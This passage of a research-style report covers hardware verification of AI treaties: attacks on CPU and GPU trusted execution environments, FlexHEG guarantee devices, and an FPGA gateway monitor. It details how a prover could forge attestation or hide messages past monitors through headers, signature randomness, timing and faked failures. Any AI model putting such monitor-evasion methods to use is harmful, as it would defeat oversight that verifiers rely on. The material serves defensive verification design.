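The 2026 attack is harder for vendors to dismiss because it needs no physical access. AMD's processors derive their signing key by hashing a root secret many times, with more hashes for older firmware. Hashes can't be reversed, so a flaw in old firmware shouldn't expose the keys of newer versions. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan processors. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including a fully patched one.

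Shen and Qin's attack builds on a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, in startup code that AMD cannot change on existing chips. When they reported the second half of the attack in April 2026, AMD answered that its internal expert saw no need for action, because an attacker would first have to exploit the known flaw. A verifier could refuse reports from that generation of processors, but it would then have to hope that nobody has privately broken a newer one.

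Intel and AMD still treat physical attacks as out of scope. Intel confirmed this in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement responding to the research, and Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view. Asad and colleagues defend this position. The vendors designed these systems to protect a cloud customer from the provider's software, and relied on the provider to guard the hardware. AMD has slightly improved protection against physical attacks by adding a memory check at startup, which its attestation reports record, but according to Shen and Qin, Battering RAM evades checks of that kind.

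An update won't close the gap in current processors. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. Older Intel processors for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel weakened the scheme on servers to cover up to a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for a hardware fix.

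### A prover who owns the building

In a public cloud, the server owner and the customer who runs programs on the servers are different parties. A large provider has thousands of customers and would probably lose far more from being caught attacking one of them than it could gain. Under an AI agreement, the prover may own the building, employ the technicians and write the software inside the protected virtual machine. It also has a motive to cheat. Because the protected data is already its own, its goal would be to obtain a signing key and forge evidence.

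Servers with these processors are also ordinary commercial products, and a key taken from one that the inspectors have never seen could be as useful as one taken from the monitored site. This is because attestation shows what software a genuine processor is running, but not where the processor is (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*).

Several remedies try to add that information. Rezabek and colleagues link the processor's report to a second security chip in the server, and the cloud provider issues that chip's certificate. AMD can issue special signing keys to registered cloud providers. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, a server's owner signs a statement about the server's identifier. Sakurai's own proposal does something similar for processors from any major vendor and adds about five milliseconds to each check. An organisation certifies the unique identifier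 of every processor it guards, and a verifier rejects any report whose identifier the organisation has not certified, even if an attacker has forged the report with a key stolen elsewhere.

All of these require trusting the organisation that guards the machine. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly assume that the data centre is a neutral party that values its reputation. That is sensible for a commercial cloud, but in a treaty the prover would be vouching for itself.

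A treaty body's inspectors could record each processor's identifier as its server enters a guarded hall, and ignore reports from any other processor. The closest existing model is the Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members keep a joint register that links processors to physical locations. Registering a machine may involve a visit by witnesses or tamper-evident radio beacons, and new entries need a majority vote.

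Somebody would then have to guard the data hall. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 25,000 servers if each holds eight, and technicians routinely open servers to replace failed parts. An attacker with access to a few servers could obtain false evidence about those few, although a sizeable forbidden job would need many. Physical access is also the main danger for an FPGA, as the extraction of keys and designs showed, but the monitors at the building's edge would need only one or two guarded rooms.

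### The newest GPUs

Published security analysis lags behind the hardware. Gu and colleagues studied the H100 on a server where confidential computing worked with only one GPU at a time. Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts the links between GPUs, so a protected job can use all eight in a server. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that the platform after that, Vera Rubin, would extend the protection to a whole rack and include NVIDIA's own Vera CPU. A verifier would then no longer have to trust Intel or AMD to protect the virtual machine, but NVIDIA would control the keys for both the CPU and the GPUs.

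The protection often slows GPUs only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026), also of Confidential.ai, compares the same work on an eight-GPU B200 server with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering users' questions. Poorly configured ones lost 30–40%, mostly because of software settings that operators could change. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed the protection was secure.

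The overhead was higher for training, at 10–13%, because GPUs exchange data constantly during training and the server has to encrypt it all. If a site like xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion, did nothing but train models, a 10% loss would be worth about $930 million. Cankaya estimated that monitors at the edge of a site that size would cost under $1 million. The comparison is rough, since Asad and Grunseid tested one server and not the traffic between servers.

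### What only the chip can record

A monitor at the edge may record nothing of a forbidden training run until somebody tries to move the result out. A GPU processes the model, the data and the code, so a feature inside it could in principle record all three. Baker and colleagues conclude that no other verification layer offers as much transparency as on-chip features. A device outside the chip has to infer what the chip did, which leaves room for error and evasion.

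Under one proposal, the GPU would sign *workload certificates* to confirm, for example, that a model came from particular code and training data, or that a particular model produced an answer. Developers have already published a limited version. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used existing confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing the model or the test questions, which shows that the technology works between parties who want to cooperate.

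Current GPU trusted execution environments would not be enough for rivals. The GPU's attestation report identifies its firmware and settings but not the job it is running. The virtual machine's report covers the software loaded at startup, so someone would have to write and examine software to record what happens afterward. Even then, the prover could disguise a forbidden model or dataset as a permitted one, which Baker and colleagues consider a difficult problem.

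Confidential computing is also optional. An operator can turn it on for declared work, collect valid certificates, and then restart the GPU with the feature off to run something else. The certificates show that particular jobs ran as declared, but do not show what the GPU did the rest of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, to be permanently active. The approved software would create a certificate for every job, and the prover could not delete any. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

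A bolder version would make the chips refuse forbidden work, or stop unless they receive regular permission. Unlike a monitor at a known site, this would help against hidden data centres. It would also give somebody the power to shut down another country's AI chips, much like the kill switch that NVIDIA denies having built. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the verifier see the prover's requests for permission but not refuse them. That might ease some fears, provided the prover believes the chip has no other way to receive a shutdown order.

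### The case for a separate device

Baker and colleagues argue that the security problem is worse inside AI chips than anywhere else in verification, because the same chip has to do the work and supply the evidence about it. Chip designers compete on speed, and security features can slow a chip or delay its release. Interviews with hardware specialists suggested that companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The specialists also favoured keeping secrets in a small, separate part of the chip that does nothing else. Baker and colleagues found that leading AI chips, such as NVIDIA's, lack such a part.

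The security record of confidential computing is one argument for an external monitor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Some were fixable, but a flaw in the hardware stays until the owner replaces the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An external monitor could be a simple device with a design that both sides examine and a supply chain chosen for security, and it could be replaced without replacing the GPUs.

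Dedicated security devices have a poor security record too, and a device outside the chip measures less precisely, so a small undeclared job might go undetected. Catching such jobs might require a sensor or tap for each GPU, which would mean making and installing millions. Existing chip features may be secure enough despite their problems.

| | GPU trusted execution environment | FPGA monitor at the building's edge |
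|---|---|---|
| Who holds the root key | NVIDIA for the GPU, and Intel or AMD for the main processor | The parties can give each monitor its own key, though the FPGA vendor's circuits still control what design it loads |
| Trusted computing base | Both chips, their firmware and the protected virtual machine; Intel's TDX alone has 19 megabytes of trusted code | The tap and its receiver, the FPGA, its bitstream and the vendor's tools |
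| Secrets stored | Identity and session keys, plus the model and data in readable form | A signing key and, briefly, fragments of the traffic |
| Repair | Firmware updates from the vendor; hardware flaws need new chips at tens of thousands of dollars each | A new bitstream that both sides approve; hardware flaws need new FPGAs at about $5,000 each |
| What the evidence covers | Firmware and settings now; code, data and models if somebody builds the software | Everything that crosses the building's edge, but nothing that stays inside |
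| Use in existing data centres | Only where the chips have the feature | Possible at most sites, if all traffic passes through the monitored point |
| Places to guard | Every server | One or two rooms, plus checks for hidden ways out |

The monitor does better on most rows, but the rows are not equally important. If an agreement limits how models are trained, the evidence from inside the GPU may outweigh all the other rows, because the edge monitor cannot supply it. If an agreement limits what a company offers its customers, most of the evidence passes through the edge anyway.

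The row about root keys is the hardest to change. Even if vendors improved the encryption, published their firmware and paid outsiders to attack it, a rival state would still have to trust a certificate that a foreign company issued. Baker and colleagues mention that the verifier, instead of the vendor, may be able to approve a chip's software. This would remove one of NVIDIA's roles, but the identity key would still come from NVIDIA's factory, and a Chinese prover might object even more to an American inspector approving the software.

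An agreement could use both kinds of evidence. To hide a violation, a prover would then have to get the results past the monitor and also forge GPU reports or otherwise explain what the GPUs had been doing. The combination works better at the building's edge than between the chips, because a tap between Blackwell GPUs records only ciphertext whenever they encrypt their links.

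## One chip both sides trust, or separate chips that check each other

An external monitor does not rely on NVIDIA's keys, but it still contains a chip that reads the prover's traffic and produces the verifier's evidence. Some researchers want rivals to design and build that chip together, openly enough that both can trust it. Others think each side should bring its own chips and watch everything the other side's chips send.

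### A device that both sides audit

The most detailed plan for a shared device is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small *guarantee processor* next to each AI chip that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. A *secure enclosure* protects the processor and the chip from tampering. If the device only has to provide evidence, the enclosure must show whether somebody has opened it. If it also has to prevent forbidden work, the enclosure must disable the AI chip before an intruder can reach the processor.

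The strongest version replaces the AI chip's network card, so that all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor. The checks then don't depend on what the AI chip reports about itself, and the evidence covers the computation as well as its results. But every AI chip needs such a device, whereas Cankaya estimated that the edge of a 200,000-GPU site would need about 150 FPGAs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the device into new AI chips, those chips would take about 4 to 8 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Adding it to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily.

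To make the guarantee processor trustworthy, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest running the logic on an FPGA, or using processors from several manufacturers and taking a majority vote. Scans and FPGAs have the limits described in earlier sections, so trust in the processor depends heavily on how the parties supervise production.

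Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that each bloc keep a representative in the factory. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and customers would receive devices at random. Inspectors would also pick about one finished device in 1,000 for much closer examination. If an attacker slipped 1,000 bad devices into production, the chance of picking at least one would be

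$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

A single bad device has only a 0.1% chance of being sampled, and Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling therefore protects the verifier, who worries about large-scale cheating, better than it protects a prover who could lose model weights. Random delivery gives the prover some extra protection, because the attacker can't easily steer a bad device to a particular data centre.

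Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that it is sound. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, became a US standard in 2006. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a backdoor, and many cryptographers now believe the NSA did. Aarne and Petrie expect suspicious states to insist on a new joint design, with the engineers justifying every choice to each other.

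Harack and colleagues prefer devices with one narrow function, placed outside the AI chip, where they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. The parties could test such a device after production, or make it together in an older factory. Joint production would avoid the limits of inspecting finished chips, but chips from an older factory are slower.

Harack and colleagues also suggest that, if no single trusted device is possible, two or more independently designed systems might compute the same hashes, with only the prover's system keeping the data. Aarne and Petrie have a similar fallback, in which each bloc makes one guarantee processor and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. Both blocs must then trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

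### Inside the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues' monitor, the *Secure Gateway Device*, connects its chips by optical fibre. Passive splitters copy the light, so each side can make every comparison with its own equipment instead of relying on a shared comparison circuit. The two sides have to agree on the glass, the wiring and the box, but not on any processor.

An answer from a chatbot would pass through the device like this:

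1. Before any traffic arrives, a device from each side helps generate a stock of random numbers.
2. The packets carrying the answer reach an *active warden*, which overwrites the parts of their headers where a sender could hide a message. It also holds packets for a short time, for example 10 milliseconds, and sends them on a fixed schedule.
3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups of an agreed size.
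4. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that processor sends, and the prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic.
5. A re-sending stage, which the prover controls, turns the light carrying the hashes into an electrical signal and back into fresh light. It also sends the hashes on a fixed schedule.
6. Another splitter shows the output of that stage to the verifier's processor, which compares it with what it sent.

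The hashes cover only the contents of the packets, so it makes no difference whether hashing or cleaning comes first.

| Attempt to cheat | What stops or exposes it |
|---|---|
| The verifier's processor sends extra data | The prover's recomputed hashes don't match |
| The verifier's processor hides a message in timing or in the light itself | The prover's re-sending stage removes it |
| The prover's re-sending stage alters a hash | The verifier's processor sees the difference |
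| The warden leaves a message in a header | Both sides compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
| The prover makes the verifier's processor skip some traffic | Nothing in the device; only guards, inspections and a second processor help |

The prover could go further and hold back each hash until its own calculation matched. Cankaya cites an older software project, N-Variant Systems, which runs several versions of a program and releases nothing until their results match. With such a rule, a rigged processor could never send a readable message to the verifier. It could still produce a wrong hash on purpose, and the verifier would learn something from the missing hash. Cankaya estimates that each deliberate fault can leak one bit, and wants the parties to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

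### Random numbers that neither side can choose

The warden can fill unused space in a packet with zeros, but some other header fields have to be unpredictable. When two computers open a connection, each starts numbering its data from a random value, because an outsider who could guess that value might be able to take over the connection.

If the prover chose the random numbers, it could use them to carry a message past the monitor. Even choosing between two possible *port numbers*, which label the ends of a connection, conveys one bit. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one bit per request, at 1,000 requests a second, would add up to about 10 megabytes a day. If the verifier chose the numbers, it could predict them and attack the prover's connections.

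Cryptographers solve this problem with a *coin-flip protocol*. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Once both have done so, they reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's, and the result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random.

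The side that reveals second learns the result first and could refuse to continue if the result is unfavorable, so the parties would have to treat refusals as faults and count them. The devices generate the numbers in bulk and the warden uses them in a fixed order, so the protocol doesn't slow the traffic down.

### Why a hash is easier to check than a signature

The cross-check works because anyone with the same packets and the published method computes the same hash. A processor that sends only correct hashes therefore cannot hide a message in them. The monitor sends no timestamps because they have no single correct value and could carry a hidden message.

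The verifier would like the monitor to digitally sign its hashes, because a signature would expose a prover that connected a different device. The prover can use the public key to check that a signature is valid, but it can't recompute the signature, because the signing key must stay secret from it. Many common signature methods mix a fresh random number into each signature, and each number gives a different valid signature. A rigged monitor could choose those numbers so that its signatures carry hidden data, as Gustavus Simmons described in the 1980s.

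The leak would be slow but still harmful. A monitor that signed once a second and hid one byte each time would take more than 30,000 years to leak a one-terabyte model, but about half a minute to leak a 32-byte encryption key it had seen in the traffic.

Some signature methods allow only one valid signature per message, which closes the gap. The older form of RSA is one, but it is vulnerable to quantum computers, and NIST's quantum-resistant replacements allow many valid signatures per message. Deriving the random number from the message doesn't close the gap either, because the prover can't check the derivation without the key.

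The prover's chip could instead contribute part of each random number after the monitor has committed to its own part, much as in the coin-flip protocol. Some Bitcoin hardware wallets have used a method like this since 2021 to stop a rigged wallet from leaking its owner's keys. The parties could also skip signatures and rely on guards to watch the fibre.

### Guessing what a hash contains

A correct hash can still leak information if the data behind it is short. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one packet with one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash every possible token in advance and match each hash to its token.

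Longer sequences are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could try $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ possibilities in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, the longest sequence the chip could cover is

$$\log_{1000}(5.2 \times 10^{20}) \approx 7 \text{ tokens.}$$

They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together. Unpredictable details in the packets, such as the time of the answer, make guessing harder still.

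Hashing packets in larger groups also saves storage. If a 100,000-GPU site sent every token in its own packet and the monitor hashed each packet separately, the verifier would collect about 200 petabytes of hashes in a year. But larger groups make each audit more work, because the protected facility has to reproduce everything the hash covers, even if that is a whole month's traffic.

The prover has to keep the original data, about 1,260 petabytes a year under the same assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Sending several tokens in each packet and compressing the records would greatly reduce the storage needed.

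### Older work on chips that nobody trusts

Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have long used several computers that compare results, mainly to guard against accidental failures. Sabotage is harder to guard against because an attacker may be able to make several chips fail in the same way. SAFER PATH, a project that Cankaya cites, splits a program's execution across banks of untrusted processors. Its security depends on using different kinds of processor, but the prototype had 30 identical cores on one FPGA.

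In 2017, Mavroudis and colleagues built Myst, a cryptographic device with more than a hundred commercial security chips. The chips work in small groups, and each chip holds only part of a secret key, so a thief needs the parts from every chip in the group. If a group had three chips from different suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that all three were compromised would be 0.1%. Splitting the work this way added less than 1% to the computation for decryption and signing.

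This result is encouraging for the monitor's signing key, which the two sides could split between their chips. It helps less with the traffic, because a chip has to read the data to hash it efficiently. The gateway design therefore lets the verifier's processor read the data and controls what that processor can send.

Wahby and colleagues' 2016 work on *verifiable ASICs* (custom chips) addresses the verifier's problem of knowing whether a result is correct. A fast chip from an untrusted foundry does a calculation and produces a mathematical proof that it did so correctly. A slower chip from a trusted foundry checks the proof. This is worthwhile only if producing and checking the proof takes fewer resources than doing the whole calculation on the slow chip. For some calculations, their system, Zebra, matched or outperformed the trusted chip working alone. The team evaluated the design in simulation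 but did not manufacture it. The proof also doesn't show whether the fast chip leaks its data, so on its own it wouldn't satisfy a prover.

Hashing takes so little compute that the simplest way to check a hash is to compute it twice. Proofs could be more useful at the audits, where the verifier wants to know whether a declared model produced an answer. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, a system for such proofs, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 30 GPUs could produce 3,200 proofs in a day, the number sampled in the earlier audit example. Frontier models are much larger, however. The proofs also use slightly different arithmetic from the AI chips, so a proven answer may not match the original exactly.

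Until proofs are practical, Cankaya would use cross-checking in the audit facility too. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each install a small cluster there. All three clusters would receive the same inputs, and nothing would leave unless their verdicts matched.

Each party could do the re-runs on fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. It would send them the inputs but withhold the prover's declared answer, so a rigged chip couldn't copy it. A small trusted processor would then compare the chips' output with the declared answer. The facility needs much stricter protection against leaks than the gateway, because the verifier's programmable computers handle the prover's model weights there.

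### What can still get through

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden information could leave a site despite the warden. Their figures for model outputs and faked failures assume 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity.

| Channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | About 40 million bits per second | Make re-runs reproduce the original exactly |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond interval | Up to 19 bits per interval on a 100 Gb/s link | Send a fixed number of packets per connection |
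| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Put connections in a fixed order |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | Look for unusual failure rates |
| Data entering the site | No limit | Left to future research |

Model outputs could carry billions of times as much data as faked failures, so Cankaya and colleagues make outputs the priority for further work. The estimate for failures is rougher than it looks because it relies on how often Meta's hardware failed while training a model rather than while serving customers.

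Exact re-running may be becoming feasible. Cankaya argues that a re-run can match to the last bit if the prover records the model, the type of chip, the software and how the work was divided among chips. During normal operation, only the number of requests a chip handles together changes, and the prover can log that as a single number. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a small model, but it still needs to be faster.

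The warden doesn't restrict incoming traffic because, as Cankaya explains in the blog post on the design, customers' questions are hard to rewrite without changing their meaning.

### What each side still has to trust

As of June 2026, the gateway existed only as the slow software simulation mentioned earlier. The simulation can show that the steps fit together, but not that real chips can carry them out on a fast link or survive an attack. Other researchers have built some of the parts. NetWarden, a cleaning device from Rice University, runs at 100 Gb/s on a reprogrammed network switch and can track 200,000 connections at once. But it is designed for an owner who trusts it, and nobody had yet built such a warden in FPGA logic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that parts would cost much less than salaries.

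Like any monitor at the building's edge, the gateway needs guards to block other ways for data to leave, and someone has to check that the splitters are where the plans show them. Cankaya lists secure installation and power supply among the unsolved problems, and power lines can carry signals.

Cross-checking protects the prover better than the verifier. The prover can recompute every hash, so it will notice if the verifier's processor sends something else. The verifier has no such check, so it has to trust its processor completely, even though the chip sits in the prover's building. If the prover tampered with the chip to make it ignore a forbidden job's packets, the prover would also leave those packets out of its own calculation, and the hashes would still match.

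A second processor from a different supplier would help. If the prover had a 10% chance of secretly compromising each one, and the chances were independent, it would have a 1% chance of compromising both. The chances would not be independent if both chips came from the same foundry or shared a ready-made circuit for reading network traffic. For this reason, Cankaya recommends building taps from several simple devices with separate supply chains.

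Cankaya's rule that each side should trust only chips made at home would exclude AMD's most advanced FPGAs for the US as well as China, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Both sides might have to use slower chips.

Slower chips may be good enough if the parties spread the work. A standard unit of 256 GPUs sends out only about 0.77 Gb/s when serving a chatbot. Cankaya and colleagues cite an FPGA circuit for SHA-3 that handles about 34 Gb/s on a Virtex-7, a member of Xilinx's old 7-Series. One such circuit could hash the output of more than 40 units. Even if real traffic were a hundred times that estimate, three circuits could serve each unit. But the parties would have more places to guard, since a site with 100,000 GPUs has about 390 such units, while the gateway design needs only one or two rooms.

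### When the chips disagree

A mismatch can come from bit errors, so it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The Ethernet standard for 400 Gb/s links allows up to one wrong bit in ten trillion. At full speed, a link at that limit would have about 3,500 errors a day. Real links usually do much better, but the monitor may make more errors than the main receiver because it receives only a small share of the light. If the verifier's processor misses one packet that the prover recorded, the two sides' hashes for the whole group of packets won't match.

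Each packet carries a checksum, so the processor can tell when one arrives damaged. It could report the damage and leave the packet out. But the prover can't see what happened inside the verifier's receiver, so it can't check whether the report is true. Each report is another small opportunity to hide a message, so the parties would have to limit how many they accept.

When the two chips disagree, any computer can calculate the correct hash and show whose chip was wrong, provided both sides agree on which packets crossed the fibre. If they disagree about the packets, recalculating the hash won't settle the dispute, because two conflicting records don't show which side is at fault. A third party's receiver on the same fibre could break the tie. The device could also keep the last few seconds of raw traffic in a sealed memory that opens only with both sides' consent, though that memory would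 be an attractive target for the verifier.

The verifier's processor also needs a way to raise an alarm, for example if it detects that the prover's re-sending stage has changed a hash. Its normal route to the verifier runs through that same stage, which could change or block the warning. A separate line would give the processor a new way to leak data. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open research question. Signed summaries of all the hashes so far would let the verifier detect changes or gaps later, provided the signatures don't carry hidden messages.

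Deciding who is to blame is partly a political problem. The investigation Cankaya proposes would reveal more and more information until the parties could tell whether a fault came from error or malice. If it ended without an answer, they could treat the affected period as unmonitored, as they would if a seal were broken.

Neither type of device solves the problem of hidden data centres, so the parties to a treaty would still need to know where the AI chips are. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chips, factories and data centres, backed by random inspections and the work of intelligence agencies. FlexHEG could help more than a gateway if its chips could not run without permission, but somebody would still have to find and register the millions of existing chips that lack such devices.

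### The place of the FPGA

In the gateway design, neither side has to trust the other's FPGA. The prover doesn't need to read, rebuild or co-sign the verifier's bitstream, because recomputing the hashes catches any wrong output. As long as the hashes still followed the agreed method, the verifier could fix a mistake in its own circuit without the prover's permission, so the prover couldn't delay the repair.

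Using separate chips would also restore part of the classic argument for FPGAs, which publishing the circuit weakens. Only the gateway's function has to be public, such as the type of hash and the size of each group. Each side can keep its layout secret and choose a new one for every chip. Cankaya and colleagues rely on this when they describe FPGAs as harder to attack through the supply chain, except for fixed parts such as the input and output circuits.

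The attacks on configuration files (bitstreams) remain a problem for the verifier, whose FPGA would sit in the prover's building and would still need guards and both bitstream protections. The prover can more easily protect its own re-sending stage from physical attack because it controls the building, but it would have to make sure that the verifier's side hadn't sabotaged that stage at the factory.

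Acting as the warden is the hardest job for an FPGA in this design. The FPGA has to alter live traffic, track every open connection and send packets on time, and a fault would interrupt the prover's service to its customers. Both sides can check its output only after the packets have left, unless they accept a longer delay. Cankaya considers building a warden in FPGA logic one of the projects most ready for engineers to start.
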